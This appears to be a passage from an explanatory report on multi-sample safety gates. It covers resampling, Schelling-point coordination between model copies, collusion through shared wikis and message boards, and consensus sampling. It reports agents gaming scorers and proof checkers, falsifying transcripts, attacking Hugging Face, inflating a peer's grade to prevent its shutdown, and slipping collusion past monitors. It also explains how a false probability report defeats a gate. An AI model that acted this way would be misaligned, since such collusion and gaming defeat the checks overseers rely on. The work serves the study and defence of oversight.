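The escalation rate falls whether a model has become safer or merely more consistent, but a company can use cases with known answers to distinguish the two. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of their problems, about 174, with labels and used them to find the point at which to stop training, before the collapse. A gate would need many more, because if the model wrongly agrees on one case in 200, a sample of 174 would contain, on average, fewer than one such case.

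## Can a model make its separate samples match on purpose?

Training can make a model's samples agree without anyone intending it. A model with its own goal might also try to make them agree, but often it wouldn't have to, because a strong enough preference makes the samples match anyway.

### What resampling catches and misses

Suppose a company samples one model five times and deletes a database only if all five samples approve. If each sample approves a particular wrongful deletion with probability q, independently of the others, all five approve with probability q⁵. Over m attempts, the chance that the deletion passes at least once is 1 − (1 − q⁵)ᵐ.

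| Chance that one sample approves | The deletion passes on one attempt | It passes at least once in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 47% |
| 90% | 59% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 95% | over 99.9% |

Resampling works well against a model that approves the deletion only occasionally, but it does very little against one that approves it nearly every time. If each sample has a 99% chance of approving, even a gate that requires 100 approvals out of 100 would pass the deletion 37% of the time. This can happen without any coordination or shared information between the samples.

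The last column matters because agents often retry after a refusal. The 47% figure applies only if nobody looks at the failed attempts. When each sample is equally likely to approve or refuse, five samples split 94% of the time. If the gate sends the first split to a person who stops the agent, the deletion gets through only about 3% of the time, no matter how many times the agent would have retried.

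Deliberate matching matters when a model has no strong preference among several harmful options or would misbehave only in selected cases, because its samples then have to make the same choice without communicating.

### Schelling points

People face this problem too. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) describes two players who each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if their numbers match. Random choices would match 1% of the time. People often do better by choosing 1, 50 or 100, because these numbers stand out. Such a choice is called a focal point, or a Schelling point after the economist Thomas Schelling.

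A Schelling point works only if the same choice stands out to both players. If 1 is the obvious choice to one player and 50 to the other, careful reasoning may not help either player. Copies of one model have an advantage, since whatever stands out to one copy will probably stand out to the others.

Two copies can also give the same answer without trying to match, because the model tends to give that answer anyway. This is called default similarity. If a model changes its answer in order to match, that is strategic similarity. An experiment can distinguish the two, even though a gate that only counts votes can't.

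### Ballestero and colleagues' experiment

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models and 301 people in the United States to name things from 12 topics, such as a city, a colour or a positive number, under three conditions. In the first, any valid answer would do. In the second, a participant earned a reward only by giving the same answer as another participant, and in the third only by giving a different one. People could earn real money, while the models were only told of a reward. Each model answered every question 50 times in each condition, with no memory shared between answers.

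The agreement rate is the chance that two separate answers match. For two copies of a model, it is the sum of the squares of each answer's probability. A model that names Paris 80% of the time and Tokyo 20% has an agreement rate of 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%.

| Condition | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 52% |
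| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Much of the copies' agreement was there by default, but the models also shifted from their usual answers to ones that another player was more likely to expect. They chose the number 1 in 5.8% of answers when any positive number would do, and in 78.8% when they had to match. The letter "e" went from their fifth most common choice when any letter would do to half of their answers when they had to match.

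The rise from 58% to 72% probably understates this adjustment. The prompts that offered a reward also told the models to think thoroughly, unlike the plain prompt. When Ballestero and colleagues added that instruction to the plain prompt, agreement among copies of the 14 models still available fell from 57% to 45%. Those 14 models averaged about 73% when rewarded for matching, so the reward seems to have added about 28 percentage points.

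Individual models also varied widely around these averages. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with itself 61% of the time by default, 85% when rewarded for matching and 12% when rewarded for differing, so it could control its similarity fairly well. Gemma 3 27B stayed at 92% or 93% in all three conditions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with itself less when rewarded for matching (79%) than by default (89%). Gemma showed no sign of strategy, but it would still be a poor source of repeated votes because its second answer almost always repeats its first.

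Copies of a model were much worse than people at giving different answers on purpose. They had alternatives to choose from, since copies agreed only 12% of the time when Ballestero and colleagues had models list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random. But two copies that look for an obscure answer may well find the same one. This weakness does little to protect a gate, because the copies of a model that wants to block an action can all give the same answer, a refusal.

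These figures are for pairs of samples, and a gate with five voters is harder to satisfy. If a model gives one answer 85% of the time and spreads the rest thinly over many others, two samples match about 72% of the time, but all five match only about 44% of the time. The tested models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the measured percentages may not apply to current ones.

### What changes the agreement rate

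Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference. It raised agreement by 1.7 percentage points when models were rewarded for matching and lowered it by 2 points when they were rewarded for differing. Telling a model that its partner was a person changed agreement by about one point in either case. The models mentioned the partner's identity in their written reasoning, but this mostly didn't change their answers. A company would therefore gain little by hiding from voters that the others are copies, at least if the voters already know they need to match someone.

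Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, has a larger effect. Ballestero and colleagues tested ten models at the lowest and highest temperatures that each allowed. Agreement rose at the lowest temperature and fell at the highest in all three conditions. Even at the highest temperature, copies of a model matched more often than people did, both when matching was rewarded and when differing was rewarded. In a gate, a higher temperature would also make honest samples disagree more about harmless actions.

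Giving a model different characters to play also had a limited effect. Ballestero and colleagues built 50 personas from the age, sex, occupation, ethnicity and education of their human participants. The personas made the models' answers more like people's, but copies of the same model still agreed with each other more than people did in every condition. Gates that have one model vote in several roles depend on a similar technique.

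Pairing different models helped more, reducing agreement from 72% to 52% when matching was rewarded. The reduction can be much larger when the models have to produce the same exact phrase. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a game about choosing titles for wiki pages, two copies of Qwen3-8B would choose the same title with probability 0.30 and two copies of Gemma 3 27B with probability 0.64, but one copy of each with probability 0.054.

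Ballestero and colleagues also found that pairs of models that agreed more by default tended to agree more when they had an incentive to match. A company could therefore ask models ordinary questions, without mentioning a partner, to get a rough idea of which ones could easily match on purpose.

### Answers that are harder to match

Naming a city is an easy test because any conspicuous city will do. Aharon and colleagues used questions with fixed options that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Their main comparison pooled the answers of several open-weight models. When told simply to pick an option, the models agreed more than people did. When told to coordinate, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

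On the Nottingham questions, the models favoured options that were central in some way, while people drew on a wider range of cues, including cultural ones. When the models were also told to choose the most culturally relevant option, they did as well as people or better. This suggests that a prompt shared by all the voters can give them a Schelling point they would otherwise lack.

Longer reasoning didn't help. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option. That habit can't produce a match when each copy sees the options in a different order, as happened here. If every copy saw the same order, as might happen in a gate, choosing the first option would be a very good way to match.

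Signals are harder to match than names, because they need a shared code. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can signal by leaving a light on or off, which loses no points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. "On means cat" and "on means dog" would work equally well, but the players can't agree on one beforehand, so the best strategy is to remove the wall and take a certain 5 points.

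Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on means cat", so its copies interpreted each other's signals correctly. GPT-5.2 sometimes read the same signal as "dog", and each model described its own code as the natural one. A mixed pair could therefore fail even though each player had reasoned about what the other would expect.

In this game, telling models that their partner was an identical copy made them do worse. As Alice, GPT-5.2 had removed the wall about 75% of the time. After being told, it did so only about 5% of the time. Otherwise it relied on a shared code that didn't exist and turned on the light whether it saw a cat or a dog, which gave Bob no information. Ballestero and colleagues may have seen almost no effect from telling models this because their task was easier. An answer to their questions only had to be conspicuous, whereas Alice's signal also had to distinguish a cat from a dog.

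Newer models were not reliably better at the game. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

Copies of a model match each other's answers well when the situation itself favours one answer. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents had to settle conflicts over goals without talking to each other. With five of the seven models, the agents agreed on more than 90% of these conflicts in the first round. With one of those five, Gemma 4 12B, they agreed on 99%.

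### More players and stronger models

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in one-shot games and told each only that its counterparts ran the same model. They scored the results from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 set at a standard game-theoretic benchmark for players who can't coordinate.

Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of seven types of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four, including the one that rewarded different choices. Several small open-weight models scored below −0.5 in that game because their copies kept choosing the same thing. Newer models may therefore have less trouble choosing differently than Ballestero and colleagues' models did.

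Larger groups did much worse. Sinishaw and colleagues put four to six copies into two teams, which earned more if they split their choices in similar proportions. The best score was 0.13 with two options, and every model scored below zero with three. The researchers left out Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna to save money, so these results may not hold for stronger models. A vote is also simpler than a team game, because each copy only has to choose "approve".

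Groups can struggle to coordinate even when they get several tries. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) describes groups that adjusted their guesses over several rounds, using feedback only on the group as a whole. Larger groups did worse, and the decline was often steeper for language models than for people. Some people made the task easier for the others by keeping the same guess throughout a game, but no model did.

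The strongest evidence that models can match on harder tasks comes from the newest models. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write programs that play cooperative games. Each agent received its own wording of the instructions, worked alone for up to two hours, and could test its program only against partners it had written itself. Chirra and colleagues then paired programs from separate runs.

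In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked V2, programs written by GPT-6 Astra scored 213 on average when paired with themselves and 211 with programs from other runs. Players trained by an older method, in which each learns only by playing with itself, scored 195 with themselves and 40 with players from other runs. Programs written by different models also worked together, and the best mixed pairs combined GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1. Weaker models did worse. Prior knowledge of the games may have helped, but GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six standard kitchens when asked.

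This compatibility depended on what the agents were trying to do. When Chirra and colleagues told them to maximise the score of a program paired with itself, the more capable models wrote programs whose scores dropped more when paired with strangers. When told to work well with strangers, the more capable models did better at that too. So the match was partly strategic, and more generally capable models were better at producing it.

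A voter in a gate has fewer opportunities than a program in a long game, which can watch its partner and adapt. The voter gives one answer and can't spend two hours testing a strategy. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that models from different companies can't find compatible strategies. Ballestero and colleagues' 52% came from older models that had a single try.

### What a model would need to exploit a gate

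To get a harmful action through a gate by matching its samples on purpose, a model would have to recognise that its answer is one of several votes and prefer the harmful action. Its copies would have to reach the same answer without communicating, and the gate would have to check only agreement. The experiments mainly bear on whether copies can reach the same answer without communicating.

Separate samples can match easily when the only options are "approve" and "refuse". The proposal already specifies the action, so copies that favour it don't need a Schelling point. They do need one when each voter writes its own command, because there may be many ways to do the same harm. Matching is easier if the gate treats loosely similar commands as the same.

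The samples would find it harder to agree on when to misbehave. A model that approved every wrongful deletion would fail the company's tests, so to avoid detection it would have to approve only some. If each of its five samples approved a random tenth of wrongful deletions, the chance of all five approving a given one would be 1 in 100,000. To match more often, they would need to use the same feature of a case as the signal to approve. That signal could be an arbitrary code, like the light in Hayler and colleagues' game, but such codes often failed. It could also be something more natural, such as whether the case looks real or like a test. The samples might judge that in the same way, but none of these experiments tested it.

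The experiments don't show whether a model would recognise a gate, because the prompts explained the game and the reward. A voter might see only a support ticket and a question about whether to delete the database. It would then have to infer that other samples were answering the same question and that their agreement mattered.

These results also don't show whether a model would prefer the harmful action. The models matched because their instructions rewarded matching, and the answers were harmless. The 72% agreement rate therefore measures how well the models can match, not how often copies would collude. A model that objects to a wrongful deletion will refuse it even if it can predict its copies well.

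Even perfect matching may not be enough if the gate also checks something other than the copies' agreement. An ordinary program could refuse to delete any database that customers had used that week, however the copies voted. A unanimity gate could also include an honest voter from another company. The 52% agreement between different models is weak evidence about that case, because both models in each pair were trying to match, while an honest voter would be judging the deletion itself. If it correctly voted to refuse, the dishonest copies could match it only by refusing too.

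## Do AI instances collude when they can leave messages for each other?

Copies of a model that can't communicate have to guess what the others will choose. Copies that can leave messages for each other don't.

Suppose the five voters reviewing the database deletion run on separate machines but share a folder of temporary files. The first voter mistakes the live database for a test copy and leaves a note saying it is a test copy. If the other four follow the note without examining the evidence themselves, the gate counts five votes but is no more reliable than the first voter.

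These voters could all be honest. But a dishonest one could use the same folder to tell the others which deletions to approve. The voters would then avoid the hardest part of coordinating without messages, which is agreeing on when to misbehave.

### Two message boards that OpenAI did not intend

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, intending to keep them isolated from one another. But about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a package registry, the internal store from which they downloaded software. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

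Most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had received impossible tasks because of a mistake in the test. They wanted to fool the program that scored them. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the others. Agents also worked on falsifying their own transcripts, and METR found successful falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all of it small in scale. This is a problem for any gate whose voters judge an action from a record of what the agent has done.

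METR's account is incomplete. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and looked almost only at 7–13 July. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. Some messages were missing from their data, and METR did not check OpenAI's account of what happened before July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI first disclosed the message board on 5 August at a security conference.

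Sydney Von Arx and three co-authors reported the other case on 4 September, in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. On an old, almost unused German wiki, they found about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had timed questions to answer using the web, which they were supposed to be able to read but not write to. They used the wiki to ask for answers, pool results and share ways around their restrictions. Their first successful post was on 24 May. Activity jumped on 16 June and stopped abruptly on 22 June.

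Much of this account is inference. Von Arx and her co-authors could see the posts but not the agents' reasoning, and they don't know whether the task was part of training or testing. They think OpenAI intervened, because visits from addresses linked to the company began the day before the posts stopped. They also think these agents were probably not the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Clark reported in *Import AI 472* (2026) that OpenAI has since acknowledged what it calls the "wiki incident". How so many agents came to use the same obscure wiki is still unknown.

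The agents in these two cases were not voting. But a company that runs five voters in five separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments) might well assume that their votes are independent, and OpenAI's agents were in separate sandboxes too. The cases are much weaker evidence of how often agents collude than of whether they can. Only a small share of the agents launched in July joined the registry board, and many of those that joined had a task they couldn't complete honestly.

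### A quiz with a shared wiki

Nobody can rerun those incidents to see what caused them, so Tan and colleagues built a small imitation of the wiki case. Between 2 and 128 copies of a model take the same four-question quiz at the same time. Each question asks what share of workers in some US state have construction jobs, and the correct answers are random numbers, so no copy can know them from training. Half the copies can look up the first and third answers in their private notes, and the rest can look up the second and fourth.

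The copies share a wiki that has no search, page list or record of recent changes. A copy can read a page only by typing its exact title, so two copies can communicate only if they independently choose the same title (a Schelling point). In each round, every copy may add text to one page, may then read one page, and finally answers. The prompt forbids sharing answers with anyone or using anyone else's. It mentions that anyone taking the quiz can edit the wiki, but not that the others are copies of the same model.

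In each round, the copies with the answer in their notes are holders and the rest are seekers. Each seeker in each round counts as one chance. A chance counts as a use if the seeker answers correctly after reading a page on which another copy wrote the answer. The collusion rate is

uses / chances

A game with four copies has two seekers in each of four rounds, so there are eight chances for a seeker to use another copy's answer. If seekers do so twice, the rate is 25%. Tan and colleagues preferred this rate to a count of games with any collusion, because larger games offer more chances. With 16 copies of Qwen3-8B, seekers used another copy's answer at least once in 99% of games.

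| Model | Collusion rate, 2 copies | 16 copies | 128 copies | Holders who posted their answer (16 copies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 34% | 73% | 93% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 58% | 87% | 89% |
| Qwen3-4B | 24% | 38% | 46% | 95% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 22% | 42% | 42% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 3% | 13% | 3% |
| Average | 17% | 39% | 56% | |

Every model colluded more in large groups, but the differences between models were as striking as the effect of group size. Qwen3-32B's holders hardly ever posted, so there were few messages to find. Gemma's holders posted less often than Qwen3-8B's, but Gemma's copies were much more likely to choose the same title.

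Qwen3-4B's holders almost always posted, and 86% of its seekers also posted, making up a number when they had no answer. With 16 copies, Qwen3-4B's seekers gave another copy's wrong number as their answer in 22% of opportunities, and Qwen3-14B's did so in 20%. The collusion rate excludes these cases because the answer is wrong. They may be the study's most relevant result for a gate, because copying produced false agreement. Across the five models, seekers who saw only wrong numbers adopted one 77–95% of the time.

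### Why more copies collude more

The rate would rise with group size even if no copy changed its behaviour, because a seeker needs only one holder to have posted under the title it reads. Let c be the chance that a given holder has done so, and u the chance that the seeker uses an answer it finds. If there are h holders and nobody posts made-up numbers, the seeker colludes with probability

u (1 − (1 − c)ʰ)

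Suppose 60% of seekers read a popular title under which each holder posts 35% of the time, the other 40% read titles no holder uses, and seekers always use what they find. In a pair, which has one holder, the collusion rate is 0.6 × 0.35, or 21%. With 16 copies there are eight holders, and the rate is 0.6 × (1 − 0.65⁸), or 58%. These invented inputs reproduce Qwen3-8B's measured rates. They also cap the rate at 60%, because 40% of seekers would look in the wrong place however many holders there were.

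Tan and colleagues did this calculation with the titles and habits they observed in pairs, and allowed for made-up numbers. Across 50 groups of up to 16 copies, the predicted rate differed from the measured rate by a median of 1.3 points. A company could therefore learn a good deal about a small panel by testing two copies.

Larger groups mostly colluded more than predicted. With 128 copies, Gemma reached 93% (predicted 79%) and Qwen3-8B reached 87% (predicted 75%). The calculation assumes that a copy behaves the same way whatever the others have written, which isn't true in a crowded wiki.

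Gemma's copies imitated each other. Some copies had no answer in the first round but had one in the second, after reading a page of notes. In 64-copy games, these copies posted their answer 38% of the time when the page had 16 to 31 notes and 68% of the time when it had 32 to 63. To check that the page was the cause, Tan and colleagues copied pages from 64-copy games into two-copy games. Posting in the two-copy games rose from 20% to 63%, close to the 67% in the 64-copy games.

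Gemma's copies seem to have treated the notes as a sign of what everyone else was doing, rather than posting to return a favour for a useful answer. Posting rose more when the notes gave values for a different state (65%) than when they gave the answer the copy had been looking for (42%).

Qwen3-8B's copies, by contrast, sometimes gave up on the wiki and guessed after reading a page with only their own note on it. In pairs, 23 of the 72 copies that had read such a page later did this, compared with none of the 28 that saw another copy's note. Large groups rarely leave a page with a single note, and allowing for this raises the prediction for 128 copies to 86%, almost exactly the measured rate. Tan and colleagues noticed this pattern only after the original prediction had failed, so the close fit isn't an independent test of it.

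Qwen3-4B's seekers gave extra weight to numbers that several notes agreed on. When a page already showed the right answer, adding a note that agreed raised the share of seekers who used that answer from 54% to 75%, and adding a wrong note lowered the share to 38%. If a gate's voters behaved like this, showing them a running tally would make early votes count more than once.

### Rules, capability and mixed models

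Tan and colleagues also ran 14 models in groups of 16, with and without the rule against sharing. The rule lowered collusion in eight models, by 7 to 55 points, and made no clear difference in four. In the other two, Gemma 3 27B and gpt-oss-120B, collusion was higher with the rule. Mentioning sharing in the rule may have prompted it, but the experiment can't show whether that was the cause.

Removing the rule against sharing had the largest effect on Claude Opus 4.6. Its copies never colluded under the rule. Without it, they settled on one page title, posted every value in their notes, and used each other's answers in 55% of the cases where they could. This is better described as teamwork than collusion, since the prompt no longer forbade sharing. But it means that the copies could coordinate all along and that only the rule had stopped them. Such a rule works only if the model obeys it,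 which a company can't assume if the model may be dishonest.

Other models sometimes collude when given the chance. In *Voluntary Collusion in Competing LLM Agents with Secret Tools*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents in two games a secret way to collude and described it as unfair and harmful to others. The agents still used it when it gave them an advantage.

More capable models did not collude more in the quiz. Without the rule, the collusion rate showed no clear trend with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. With the rule, the rate fell as scores rose, but that trend depended on the four Claude models, which almost never colluded. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 rarely used the wiki even when they were free to share.

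This is weak evidence that capability is harmless. Tan and colleagues turned the models' reasoning off or to its lowest setting wherever they could, whereas Chirra and colleagues gave their coding agents up to two hours to work out a compatible strategy. The groups of more than 16 copies also ran almost entirely on open models with at most 32 billion parameters.

Mixing models reduced collusion modestly. In all 32 mixed groups that Tan and colleagues could compare, the collusion rate was below the weighted average of the rates for groups made up of each model alone. Eight copies of Qwen3-8B and eight of Gemma colluded in 60% of chances, compared with a weighted average of 66%. But 16 copies of Qwen3-8B alone colluded in 58%, so replacing half of them with Gemma did not reduce collusion. Mixes of three models had rates 9 to 16 percentage points below the weighted average, a larger reduction.

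The reduction occurs because the models favour different page titles, so each model's copies mostly find each other. In a group of four Qwen3-8B and four Gemma copies, the Qwen seekers colluded in 40% of chances, against 37% when four Qwen copies played alone. The figures for Gemma were 50% and 52%. A mixed group behaves roughly like several smaller groups. If that holds at larger sizes, splitting 128 copies between two models would help little, because 64 Qwen3-8B copies still colluded in 78% of chances.

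*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) found that interaction can amplify individual models' biases or overturn their preferences, and that these effects don't grow in proportion to the number of agents.

These results cover only the sharing of quiz answers, which breaks a rule but hurts nobody. A model that shares answers might still refuse to approve the deletion of a customer's database. Collusion in the quiz also requires only that one copy with an answer and one copy looking for it find each other, while a four-of-five gate passes a harmful action only if four voters act on the message. The quiz measures how readily copies find and trust each other's notes, but an attack on a gate would require more than that.

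### When copies judge each other's work

Experiments in which models review or vote on each other's work more closely resemble a safety gate. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate an action as safer and more correct when they believe they took it themselves. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve a code patch that followed a prompt injection. The bias was strongest when a model judged an action it had just produced and weaker for actions by other models or people. The agent that proposes a deletion should therefore not vote on it.

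Models may also protect another AI agent. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a record of past interactions with another agent and a task that could affect that agent's survival, such as grading its work when a poor grade would lead to its shutdown. The models were not told to protect the agent, but all eight sometimes did, for example by inflating its grade. They did so more often when the agent had been cooperative in the past interactions.

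*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of those models, confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. It also tested four models and found that they protected a human employee from dismissal about as much as they protected an AI agent from shutdown. That counts against a special loyalty among AI systems, but a lenient voter is still a problem for a gate, whatever the reason for its leniency.

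Voters can also collude when losing a vote has consequences for them. CivAI's *PewDiePie saw AI collusion in the wild* describes a YouTuber who had eight copies of one model propose answers and vote for the best. He told them that copies whose ideas got too few votes would be wiped and replaced, and they began voting so that none would be removed. This is an anecdote, but a gate could plausibly create a similar incentive. If a company penalises an agent whenever the gate blocks its proposal, voters who know this have a reason to approve the proposal that is unrelated to its merits.

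Supervisors may miss collusion even though they can read the messages that agents exchange. In *Who Else Is In?* (2026), agents used hints in ordinary public discussion to find willing partners for collusion, sometimes without being told to signal. Monitors that could read the whole conversation missed many of these exchanges.

But copies of a model don't always take the same side. Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 100 agents work on 71 mathematical problems with a message board, private messages and a shared library of accepted proofs. The agents all ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the same core instructions and a ban on cheating. After they had honestly solved 37 problems, one agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs. Others learned the trick from the library, and within 27 minutes the group had got fake proofs accepted for the remaining 34 problems.

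In Clark's summary, 9% of the agents exploited the flaw, another 5% hesitated and then joined in, and 62% never noticed it. The other 24% refused and protested by warning their peers, filing complaints or boycotting the task. According to the technology site tbreak, the same split appeared in independent runs.

The protesters failed because they had no power to block a fake proof, and nobody was reading their complaints at the time. A gate would give them that power. If five voters were drawn at random from this group and only the protesters voted to refuse, a gate requiring all five to approve would stop a fake proof about 75% of the time, and a gate requiring at least four would stop it about 35% of the time. These estimates are rough because agents busy with their own proofs might notice more if asked to review one.

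The protesters had discovered the cheating through the same library that spread it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* points out that cutting off communication would have removed this way of detecting the cheating without preventing it. A gate can avoid much of that loss by collecting votes separately and only then letting the voters see each other's work, while a new objection can still send the case to a person.

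## Can a gate limit what a dishonest model gets through?

A gate that compares the models' probabilities instead of counting their votes can put a mathematical limit on how often a dishonest model gets a harmful output through. The limit holds even if nobody knows which model is dishonest or which outputs are harmful.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, describe such a gate, which they adapted from an algorithm for copyright protection. The designer starts with k models and chooses two numbers: s, how many of the models she is counting on to be safe, and R, how many attempts the gate may make. The gate then works like this:

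1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it draft an output.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to that draft.
3. Average the s lowest of these probabilities, divide by the average of all k, and accept the draft with the resulting probability.
4. If the gate rejects the draft, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

The gate usually accepts a draft when all the models give it about the same probability, because the ratio in step 3 is then close to 1. If only a dishonest minority favours the draft, the s lowest probabilities are all small, so the gate nearly always rejects it.

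### A worked example

Suppose an agent has to free up storage. It can compress old logs (A), move them to cheaper disks (B) or delete a customer's database (U, for unsafe). Two honest models and one dishonest model assign these options the following probabilities, and the designer sets s to 2.

| | A | B | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest model 1 | 0.600 | 0.399 | 0.001 |
| Honest model 2 | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.001 |
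| Dishonest model | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of all three | 0.367 | 0.299 | 0.334 |
| Average of the two lowest | 0.250 | 0.1995 | 0.001 |
| Chance that the gate accepts such a draft | 68% | 67% | 0.3% |

A model picked at random would delete the database 33.4% of the time. The gate receives a draft that does this just as often but accepts it only 0.3% of the time.

The chance that a round ends with a given output is the chance of drafting it times the chance of accepting it. In this product, the average of all three probabilities cancels out, leaving the average of the two lowest. Adding these averages for every output gives the probability that a round accepts something, which is 0.250 + 0.1995 + 0.001 = 0.4505. Kalai and colleagues call this sum Z.

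All R rounds fail with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ. With five rounds, the gate abstains 5.0% of the time. It chooses A 52.7% of the time, B 42.1% and the deletion 0.21%.

### Why the bound holds

The theorem limits the gate's risk, meaning its chance of producing a harmful output, to R times the average risk of the s safest models. In the example, that limit is 5 × 0.1%, or 0.5%.

In any one round, the chance of ending with a particular output is the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it. That can't be more than the average over any s models, including the s safest. Summing over all harmful outputs shows that one round is at most as risky as the s safest models are on average. The gate has R rounds, so its total risk is at most R times that average.

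The proof holds however the other models behave, and it applies to each request separately. A model that passes every test and turns harmful on one chosen request therefore gains nothing from its good record, as long as s models are still safe on that request.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that the gate's output has the same distribution as if the safe models had written R drafts and an adversary had then picked one or abstained. With five rounds (R = 5), the dishonest model has at most six options, and it can't choose a harmful draft unless a safe model wrote one.

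With more rounds, the gate abstains less often, and the risk rises only up to a limit. With unlimited rounds, the gate in the example would delete the database 0.001/0.4505, or 0.22%, of the time. In general, the gate multiplies the safe models' risk by no more than 1/Z. Kalai and colleagues also prove that no other rule could lower the worst-case risk without abstaining more.

### How many models have to be honest?

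The designer has to be right about s. If the company replaces the second honest model with a copy of the dishonest one, two of the three models give A and B a probability of zero, so the gate can never accept either.

| Panel | s | Deletes the database | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest models, one dishonest | 2 | 0.21% | 5.0% |
| One honest model, two dishonest copies | 2 | 96.9% | 3.1% |
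| One honest model, two dishonest copies | 1 | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| Three dishonest copies | 1, 2 or 3 | 100% | 0% |

In the second row the theorem is still true but useless, because the two safest models have an average risk of about 50%, and five times that is more than 100%. Three copies of one dishonest model assign the same probability to any given draft, so the gate accepts it at once.

Setting s to 1 restores the limit as long as one model is honest, but it also lets a single dishonest model block nearly everything. To limit both harm and forced abstention, the gate needs only a simple majority of safe models whose probabilities overlap. A vote counted by a trusted program also needs only a simple majority.

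### Overlap

The two honest models' overlap is the sum of the smaller probability for each option, which is 0.500 + 0.399 + 0.001 = 0.9. With three models, one of them dishonest, Z is at least half this overlap, and this determines how well the gate can do.

| Overlap of the two honest models | Rounds that keep abstention below 10% | Most that the gate can multiply the honest models' risk |
|---|---|---|
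| 0.9 | 4 | 2.2 |
| 0.2 | 22 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 460 | 200 |
| 0.001 | 4,605 | 2,000 |

Overlap can shrink quickly as outputs get longer. Suppose two models agree on everything except style. Wherever two wordings work equally well, one model picks the first 60% of the time and the other picks it 40% of the time. The overlap is 0.8 for a text with one such choice, 0.53 for ten independent choices, and 0.04 for a hundred. Real models may overlap more, because a model that reads its own draft so far may stick to the style it began with. But Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models overlapped very little even with the same kind of training, and they call this a crucial limitation.

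Their own test with images avoided the problem. They gave 30 prompts to Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates images. Two of the three sources generated images normally. The third hid a 20-digit card number in each image, and a decoder recovered it every time. A randomly chosen source would have produced such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling produced none in 30 attempts at any setting, and abstention fell from 37% with one round to zero with four.

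However, the two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped perfectly. The test confirms that the arithmetic works on a real model's probabilities, but it gives no evidence about how often two independently trained models would abstain.

Kalai and colleagues suggest that, to raise overlap, large models could each write a short hint for a small model that the company trusts, and the small model could then write the output. Different hints to one small model should produce more similar texts than different large models would. Nobody has shown that the output would still be good enough to be useful.

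Overlap is higher when there are only a few possible outputs, such as "approve" and "refuse", but an ordinary vote then does about as well as consensus sampling. If two honest models each approve a wrongful deletion 1% of the time and a dishonest one always does, a two-of-three vote passes it 2.0% of the time and consensus sampling with five rounds passes it 1.9% of the time. Consensus sampling would add most where models write commands or code, because two models seldom write exactly the same program and a vote would rarely find a match, but overlap is also lowest for those outputs.

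### Truthful probabilities

The gate needs the true probability that each model assigns to a draft. If a company runs the models itself, its software can calculate this probability from each model's weights by multiplying the probabilities of successive pieces of text, so a model cannot misreport it.

If another company runs the model and reports its probabilities, a false report can defeat the gate. Suppose the dishonest model in the example still always drafts the deletion but reports the same probabilities as honest model 1. All three models then appear to agree perfectly, each giving the deletion 0.001, so the gate accepts the deletion whenever it comes up, which is about 35% of the time over five rounds.

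When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of its final command is a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to that command, and no one can calculate that sum exactly for a long answer.

### Rare harms and many requests

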